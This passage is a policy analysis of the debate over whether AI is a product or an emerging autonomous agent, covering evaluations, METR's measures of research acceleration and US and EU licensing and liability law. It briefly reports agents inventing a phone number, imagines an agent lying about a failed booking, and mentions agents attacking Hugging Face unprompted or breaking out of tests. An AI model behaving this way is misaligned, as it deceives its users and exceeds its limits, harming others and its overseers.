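Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see models that are never released, which Warner's 21-day rule would not cover. They could also watch training as it happens, instead of receiving a finished model a few weeks before release. This appeals particularly to people who fear loss of control, and those who see AI as a product have little reason to object, since it gives outsiders no power over a company's products.

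But the companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role remains for government testing if companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems or hiring outsiders. One answer is that a government body can compare companies, combine its findings with classified intelligence and keep working after a dispute with a developer. Embedded evaluators would complement that body if they had to report to it what they saw.

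Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report an imminent threat within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. A promise to admit evaluators does not by itself create a duty to report. An embedded evaluator who read the engineer's logs might be bound by a confidentiality agreement and not be required to tell any official. If she told one anyway, the pending federal whistleblower bill might not protect her.

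## Measurement that could tell the two framings apart

An evaluator with full access to an AI company still needs tests that measure the right thing. Both camps support better measurement, which might also help settle their argument, because some results should differ if AI is becoming an autonomous agent. Few of the tests researchers ran in 2026 produced results that could distinguish the two views.

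### Why a saturated benchmark settles little

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and gives little weight to practical skills that are hard to examine on a computer. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test because there are right answers, but automating it would hardly change the profession. Automating court filings would change the profession a great deal, but filings are harder to test because good lawyers disagree about what they should say. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional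 work.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and it is saturated when systems do as well on it as expert humans. In the joint essay in Asterisk, all six writers thought AI might saturate every benchmark in the leading companies' 2025 technical reports by 2027 or 2028, but they disagreed about what that would show. Narayanan and Kapoor said these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure well what they are meant to measure. The two expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted a gap between scores and usefulness but thought it was smaller. They see some tests, including the research-engineering problems in RE-Bench, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

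Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. If a task is precise enough for a computer to mark, it is also precise enough for a company to train on, so models may do better on the benchmark than on similar work elsewhere. A model that can do a job may also fail the test because a website asks it to prove that it is human.

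### METR's measure of task length

METR rates tasks by how long they take people, then has AI models attempt them. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon therefore has even odds of completing a 40-hour task that resembles METR's, which does not mean it can do any job that takes a person a week.

In May 2026 METR warned that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few very long tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models now have a horizon of about a working week, which doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon would reach a working year, about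 2,000 hours, in roughly 20 months, or the middle of 2028.

Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. This is probably because companies train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to train them this way to choose a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

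Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the chart and ordinary work is growing, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. This is some of the best evidence for the product framing, since it comes from companies with a strong incentive to report fast progress. But the companies chose what to release, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

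### Giving AI an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement more directly, with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and computing power for experiments. They could not look up the answers, because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

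The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half the budget, and when automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

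The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, expected this result. Blind review would remove some of these biases, but reviewers would still disagree with one another. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same submissions, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, and the method can be repeated with each new model, so it is one of the more promising ways to track the disagreement.

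### How much faster AI makes AI research

The agent framing relies heavily on the idea that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of improving itself that makes present calculations about its limits irrelevant.

Anthropic has published one measure of how close this is. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures how much of the work AI leads, but not how much faster the company advances as a result. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little if the remaining work still limited the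 pace.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, the company's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

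METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. In November they concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their central estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

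The estimate relies on benchmark scores, which may not show how good the models are at research. Outsiders also cannot check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the index includes models that Anthropic has not released. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had barely changed.

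Anthropic's staff think they have gained far more than a factor of two. Those who used its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have exaggerated, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. It is also possible for both numbers to be roughly right. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at a share s of the work and does not help with the rest, the overall speed-up is

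1 / ((1 − s) + s/12).

This equals 2 when s is about 55 per cent. Even if AI then did its 55 per cent instantly, the company would advance only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still take as long as before to do the rest. To advance four times as fast, the company would need the same 12-fold speed-up on about 82 per cent of the work. The formula ignores limits such as computing power, but it shows why a large gain on some tasks need not lead to an explosion.

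The most important thing to know is therefore whether the unaided share keeps shrinking. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Zvi notes, however, that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public version of the report lacks the part most relevant to the dispute.

### Business adoption and help for novices

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and the US Census Bureau's business survey is one way to check this. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If it kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031.

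The question measures whether a firm uses AI, which is a poor guide to how much. An accountant who tries a chatbot once a week and a bank that runs its loan office with AI both count as users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead emphasise the number of users. They say in the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that the technology has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost a lot to buy, while most people can try a chatbot for free.

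Even a perfect survey of AI adoption would not yet show which camp is right. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, so both sides predicted slow adoption in 2026.

Trials of AI help to novices in biology have a similar limitation. Bengio and colleagues describe how, in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Laboratory work depends heavily on practical skill, so showing whether a beginner would succeed at it takes a controlled trial rather than a written test. Researchers randomly give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how many complete harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. In one such trial, with models from mid-2025, the AI group did not complete the full series of tasks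 significantly more often. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and today's models are much stronger.

A clear positive result would strengthen the case for restricting powerful models. But it would show only that AI is a powerful tool in the hands of a malicious person, not that it pursues goals of its own.

### The indicators side by side

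The predictions for biology are inferences from each camp's wider argument, since neither has made a formal forecast.

| Indicator | If AI is a product | If AI is becoming an agent | Newest reading | Main defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmarks, such as the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 | Saturation, with little effect on jobs | Saturation, with automated research close behind | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, September 2026 | Closed puzzles; the score depends on the software around the model |
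| METR's time horizon | Keeps growing on tasks a computer can mark, with little effect on real work | Keeps growing, and real work follows | About a working week, November 2026 | Only a 50% success rate; tasks differ from ordinary work |
| Shadow evaluations of open-ended research | Agents keep failing at judgement | Agents close the gap within years | Two rejections out of two, August 2026 | Tiny sample; reviewers knew an AI wrote the papers |
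| AI's share of research at Anthropic | Rises, but people still limit the pace | Rises until people no longer limit it | 26% led by AI, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | Limited gain that levels off | Gain that keeps growing | About 1.9 times the earlier rate, October 2026 | 1.1 to 2.9 depending on method; key evidence redacted |
| Share of US firms using AI | Slow rise over decades | Slow rise until strong AGI | 22%, 2026 | Ignores how much firms use it |
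| AI help to novices in biology | Modest, because practical skill is scarce | Grows with the models | No significant gain with mid-2025 models | Old models; few participants finished |
| Reliability on everyday tasks | Lags for many years | Catches up, probably within ten years | One app published with two errors, April 2026 | A single run on a single task |

### The joint essay's forecasts after a year

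The forecast about benchmarks is coming true early. The six writers said that AI might saturate even ARC-AGI-3, which tests how quickly a system learns the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that OpenAI designed, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says saturating it does not prove that AGI has arrived, because closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

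The essay also suggested that one system might saturate all the benchmarks without special tuning for each. This has not happened yet. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra has the highest overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

The writers' cautious forecast that AI would keep failing at mundane tasks is holding up. They said none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They imagined an agent that got lost in the page, failed to book and then lied about it. Kapoor and colleagues ran a comparable test early in 2026, asking an agent to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it forgot where it had stored its login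 details and gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one.

Later models still have trouble of this kind. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. This is commentary, not a controlled test. A paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan provides better evidence, and proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center (2026)). According to a summary by Kapoor and colleagues, it found that average accuracy improved rapidly while reliability improved much more slowly.

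The essay's least accurate prediction was that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". In January 2026, hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor worked uninterrupted for a week and built a web browser with more than a million lines of code. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but conceded there was "mounting evidence" of agents working on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. The attack on Hugging Face in July lasted three days, and nobody had told the agents to carry it out.

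Someone who sees AI as a product can answer that an agent that works for a long time doesn't necessarily work well. Cursor's browser was far from ready for users, and the research agents worked alone for days but produced papers that their reviewers rejected. This is a fair point about economic usefulness, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an agent can do damage without good judgement.

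The essay's claim that partial automation would speed up research "but not dramatically so" is now doubtful too. In a comment quoted by Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It says the company's July models could plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

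### Results that would not fit both

Most measurements fit both framings because the camps make similar predictions for the years before strong AGI. Some results can also be interpreted to fit after the fact. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Their position is consistent, but it means no capability test can refute their account of the economy. They also observed that each camp seems to become more certain of its own interpretation as evidence about adoption accumulates.

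The agent framing is just as easy to keep when progress is slower than forecast, since the *AI 2027* team has already moved its median dates later. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that, by the team's own scoring, the speed-up from AI help was only 17 per cent of what it had predicted for that point, although benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to the forecast. A reply added that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since passed the forecast. Revenue is a weak test of the agent framing, because an ordinary product can also sell well.

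If research at several companies kept accelerating while people did less and less of it, Narayanan and Kapoor would have trouble maintaining that bottlenecks outside the system hold AI back. They expect people and the outside world to set the pace, as Narayanan argued against Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* If research moved four times as fast with few human researchers involved, that would be a strong sign that they were wrong about research, though they might still be right that hospitals and law firms would change slowly.

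The opposite result would be stalled reliability. In 2030, for example, METR's time horizon might reach several years and every benchmark might be saturated, while agents still lost their passwords and invented phone numbers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect developers to fix such flaws, plausibly within five years of the joint essay and probably within ten. If the flaws persisted and shadow evaluations kept ending in rejection, the case for rapid self-improvement would be much weaker.

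Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction that events could disprove sooner. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting political events such as elections. A long series of preregistered forecasts would test this without anyone having to decide whether AGI has arrived, which they doubt people could tell even afterwards.

### The metrics they promised

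At the end of the joint essay, its writers said they were continuing to work together on metrics that would distinguish their two futures in advance, but they do not seem to have published any by late November 2026.

The closest substitute is CRUX, the project behind the app and the shadow evaluations. Its 17 founding researchers had varied expectations about AI and included Kapoor and Narayanan, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027*. Kapoor and Narayanan also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could have large effects. They have credited the Golden Gate Institute for AI with trying to find indicators that both camps accept.

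Kapoor debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, Narayanan debated Kokotajlo, and by September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them. These debates clarify what each side believes, but in an adversarial collaboration the opponents must also design a test together and agree, before seeing the results, on what each outcome would mean. The CSET workshop of July 2025 came close to this but produced no such test.

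Shadow evaluations would suit a collaboration between Kokotajlo's side and Narayanan's. Each side could choose half the research questions, and reviewers would judge the papers without knowing which came from an AI. Both sides could state in advance how many AI papers would have to be accepted to change their minds, and repeat the test with each generation of models. Each paper would require a few thousand dollars of model use and days of expert time.

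Measuring the pace of research is harder because the evidence is inside the companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that they protected commercial secrets and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). As with training methods, confidential reports to a government agency would largely address both concerns, and a legal duty to file them would keep the information coming if a company stopped inviting METR in.

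## Whether the shared measures lead toward licensing or toward product liability

Transparency rules, incident reports and audits mostly give people information, but each camp has reason to worry about how it will be used. People who see AI as a product may fear that a duty to publish safety plans will lead to officials deciding which models the public may use. People who expect autonomous AI may fear that these plans will serve only as evidence in lawsuits, which begin after the harm is done. A measure that reliably led to the regime one camp opposes would no longer be no-regret for that camp.

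### Five steps from disclosure to licensing

One argument is that the shared measures lead to licensing because each step fixes a weakness in the one before, and so looks reasonable when it comes up for a vote. A legislature requires developers to publish safety plans, but the plans are vague, so it requires confidential reports as well. Officials can't tell whether the reports are accurate, so it adds audits. The auditors check paperwork and not models, so it adds government tests before release. Then a test finds something alarming, the company releases the model anyway, and voters ask why nobody could stop it.

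But each step also needs a legal power that the earlier steps did not create.

| Step | New legal power | Who decides on release | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | To fine a company that publishes no plan or breaks its own | Company | California's SB 53 |
| Report | To demand information in confidence and keep it out of public records | Company | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Audit | To make a company open its files to an outsider | Company | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
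| Test before release | To demand the model itself and make the company wait | Company, after a delay | Senator Warner's July bill |
| Refuse release | To withhold permission until the developer meets a standard | Government | None in the EU or any American state |

The first four powers leave the developer free to release its model. The last requires an official with discretion to refuse a release, a standard for deciding, and a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. A legislature can grant the first four without adding any of these.

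Some laws already contain parts of the last step, however. New York will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model unless they have filed a disclosure statement, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the same rule nationally, with a fine of $10,000 a day. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds to reject an accurate one. The rule still has the legal form of a licence, because operating without filing is unlawful. To make operation depend on official approval, a later Congress would need only to let officials reject accurate filings.

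The FRONTIER Act would also supply a standard for judging a developer's precautions, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the precautions are good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors will check whether a company followed the rules. The verifier would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

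A poor assessment would not block a release. The bill would fine a company for failing to hire a verifier, withholding documents or not responding to the findings, but not for falling below the standard. It would also require the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". That clause appears among the rules for verifiers and does not specify whose corrective action it means, so a future official might use it to make a verifier's recommendations compulsory.

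The bill would also let the commerce secretary provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days without any technical assessment, and without first giving the company a hearing if the danger were too imminent. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. At a hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, unless the company challenged the law itself as unconstitutional.

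### How far governments have moved along the sequence

American measures have moved quickly. California enacted its publication duty in September 2025. In July 2026, Illinois added audits and the FRONTIER Act, which includes a suspension power, reached the House. By November 2026, California's governor was recommending a state shutdown power.

Other laws have moved the opposite way. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against discrimination, backed by risk management programmes and impact assessments (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements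 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Utah's bill to require published plans and incident reports would have been the state's first step, but it failed. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

These cases suggest that disclosure laws don't automatically lead to stricter regulation. Demand for shutdown powers grew after the Hugging Face breach, but the victim made that breach public, so even a state without a transparency law would have learned of it. The most intrusive American action so far, the June order that took Anthropic's models offline, rested on export control law and had nothing to do with disclosure rules.

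In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience requires legislators to find money and many agencies to cooperate, which the American federal government does badly. Restricting a few companies, they say, takes only a decision by the president's administration, and it is satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. If they are right, governments that neglect the ordinary measures are more likely to turn to drastic ones, and the fear that disclosure leads to licensing has the causes at least partly backwards. They also note that there had been no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers by the spring of 2026, so nobody yet knows whether passing such measures nationally would reduce the pressure for drastic ones.

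### From disclosure to the courtroom

Disclosure could equally strengthen lawsuits. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks out of a test and destroys a small firm's customer records. To win a negligence case in an American court, the firm has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Jurors have little idea what a careful AI laboratory does. They can learn what the company considered careful from its published safety framework, and what is normal in the industry from its competitors' frameworks. If the company had promised to isolate its test agents and had not done so, the firm could use the framework to prove the promise. An incident report from two months earlier would show that the company already knew of the hazard.

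Insurers could extend the effect to companies that nobody has sued. An insurer that expects to pay for such cases has a reason to charge more to a developer with a bad audit, or to refuse cover. No official would have to approve a model, but a developer with poor controls would find it expensive to operate.

Product liability is stricter than negligence because the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and asking whether a safer design was feasible. The FRONTIER Act's standard, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, is close to the first half of that test. Either a licensing office or a jury could therefore apply it, so it is hard to call the standard a step toward either regime.

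American courts have not decided whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed. She treated the chatbot app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue developers.

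Europe has gone further by expressly treating software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. A company's breach of the AI Act might therefore help a claimant, though courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties count as product safety rules.

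The directive fits the ordinary cases of the product framing much better than those of the agent framing. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Companies can't claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover its losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If someone altered a model published on those terms and the altered model caused harm, the victim might find no defendant able to pay.

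People who fear loss of control object that liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns. If the worst predictions came true, nobody would be left to sue. They therefore see liability as useful for smaller accidents but not for the catastrophe they fear most. Companies can also settle in secret, which keeps the facts from regulators and competitors who could learn from them.

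Licensing can also weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale shields the maker from most state-law claims that its design was unsafe. An AI company that expects many lawsuits might therefore prefer to be licensed, and advocates of product liability have a reason to oppose licensing even if they don't think it would slow innovation.

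### Choices that tilt a neutral rule

Legislators can draft the same measure to favour either licensing or product liability. In a guide for legislators that recommends no particular policy, Curl and Rozenshtein classify AI interventions by whether they prevent harm or respond to it and by which actor they target, from chip makers to model developers to users. They observe that interventions further upstream are less precise. A duty on the developer applies to every use of a model, including harmless ones, while a duty on a hospital or bank applies only where the harm could occur.

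| Choice | Favours licensing | Favours liability | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | Developer, before release | Whoever sells or uses the system, after harm | Developer; states may still regulate users |
| What triggers it | Computing power used in training | Harm, or a high-risk use | Computing power, with revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties |
| Who receives reports | A specialist safety agency | Courts, the public, attorneys general | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask |
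| Use in court | Barred or restricted | Allowed | No rule; verifiers have immunity |
| State law | A single federal office replaces it | Ordinary state law on injuries survives | Replaces state disclosure, audit and reporting rules; general law survives |

A computing threshold makes it easy to list the models that a licensing office would supervise, because it applies before anyone knows how people will use them. It is little help in deciding whether a particular product hurt someone. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors added spending tests to spare smaller firms, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The main duties would apply only to companies with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that built a frontier model and sold nothing would therefore escape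 most of them, as it does in California. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could only narrow the law's coverage.

Who receives incident reports may matter more than it appears to. An agency that studies accidents learns from a report and warns others, while an attorney general may see grounds for a lawsuit. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general could request developers' confidential incident reports and sue a developer that failed to file one. California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over its agents' attacks, could read about the next such attack within days. This helps the liability route, but it also gives companies a reason to describe incidents as briefly as they can.

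For verifiers, the bill relies on licensing more than liability. Someone harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. Developers could still face ordinary lawsuits, although they could argue that a verdict requiring them to disclose more would amount to a new state obligation.

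### Federal law over state law

Congress could decide the direction by displacing state law. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, paired a three-year override of state law with transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Industry groups want one national standard, but 203 state lawmakers from 42 states replied in a letter that technology companies would use the override in court to strike down other state measures, Broadband Breakfast reported. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal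 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, narrowed the override to three subjects (disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting) but gave it no end date. It also dropped the whistleblower protections, one of the measures with the widest support. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three state laws as the Act's targets.

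The clause would bar states from requiring outside approval as a condition of release. It doesn't clearly cover a power to shut down a dangerous model, so the courts would have to decide whether it does. If California enacted its governor's recommendations, the state might lose the reporting rules that both camps support and keep the shutdown power that divides them.

On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the override into a floor, which would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois could then keep stronger audits, and another state could add tests before release. But someone would have to decide which law is stricter, and the answer depends on whether AI is seen as a product or as an autonomous agent. If AI is an ordinary product, a state law that forced companies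 to publish their full test results would protect customers better than confidential reports would. But if AI is an autonomous agent, publishing the results might be less protective because it might show others how a model evades its monitors.

### Europe since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and it can go as far as ordering a model off the market. No American state has powers this strong. The Commission's powers followed a few years of legislation that began with products such as medical software, so a critic of licensing could fairly cite the EU as a case of rules growing toward licensing, as predicted.

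But the EU does not require approval before release, and the Commission must find a reason to intervene. Its powers have applied for only about four months, too short to judge how readily it will use them.

European law also connects licensing and liability. Under the revised product liability directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must take account of any recall or other safety intervention by the authorities. If the Commission ordered a model off the market, people harmed by that model could use the order in their own lawsuits. Withdrawal resembles licensing, but it would also make liability claims easier to win.

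### After the November elections

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are proposing measures of both kinds. Crowell & Moring list the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order its use after certain catastrophic incidents. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would instead let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

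Some legislators support both routes. Trahan wrote the CLAIM Act and co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Hawley is a sponsor of the AI Agent Accountability Act and the AI LEAD Act, and he also wants compulsory federal evaluations. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, combined incident reporting, a government power to halt dangerous models and liability rules in a single roadmap. The main sponsors are therefore pursuing both regimes, with liability as the remedy for ordinary accidents and emergency powers as the remedy for rare ones.

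Lau and colleagues also report that Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. That would extend the information duties to the danger the agent camp worries about most, without giving officials a new veto. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

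### What counts as an extraordinary intervention

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. Thompson praises Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay and accepts much of its economics, because more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 per cent. But he asks what happens if they are wrong, since a model that builds a better model would have no precedent. Cars changed the world, but they did not redesign themselves into weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan quote his conclusion that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep dangerous products off the market.

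Requirements to publish, report and audit score low on all three parts of Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 test for "extraordinary" measures (precaution, burdens on people not responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking). They don't stop anyone from building or selling anything, and they come from ordinary statutes. Refusing to allow a release scores high on precaution even when a legislature has authorised the refusal.

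Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about responsibility concerns misuse, where a criminal does the harm and the restriction falls on a toolmaker. It applies less well to loss of control. When a company's own agents break out of a test and attack another firm, no outside criminal is involved, and under the product framing the company is responsible. By their test, restricting that company is therefore less extraordinary than imposing a restriction meant to stop hackers. They do not draw this distinction in their reply to Thompson.

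Kapoor and Narayanan also demand that people who want extraordinary measures say where they would stop, including whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. They expect that, without a stated limit, calls for control will grow as AI improves and spread to later technologies. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and worked partly because enriched uranium is scarce. They think AI has no comparable bottleneck, so a government determined to enforce controls would have to keep extending them.

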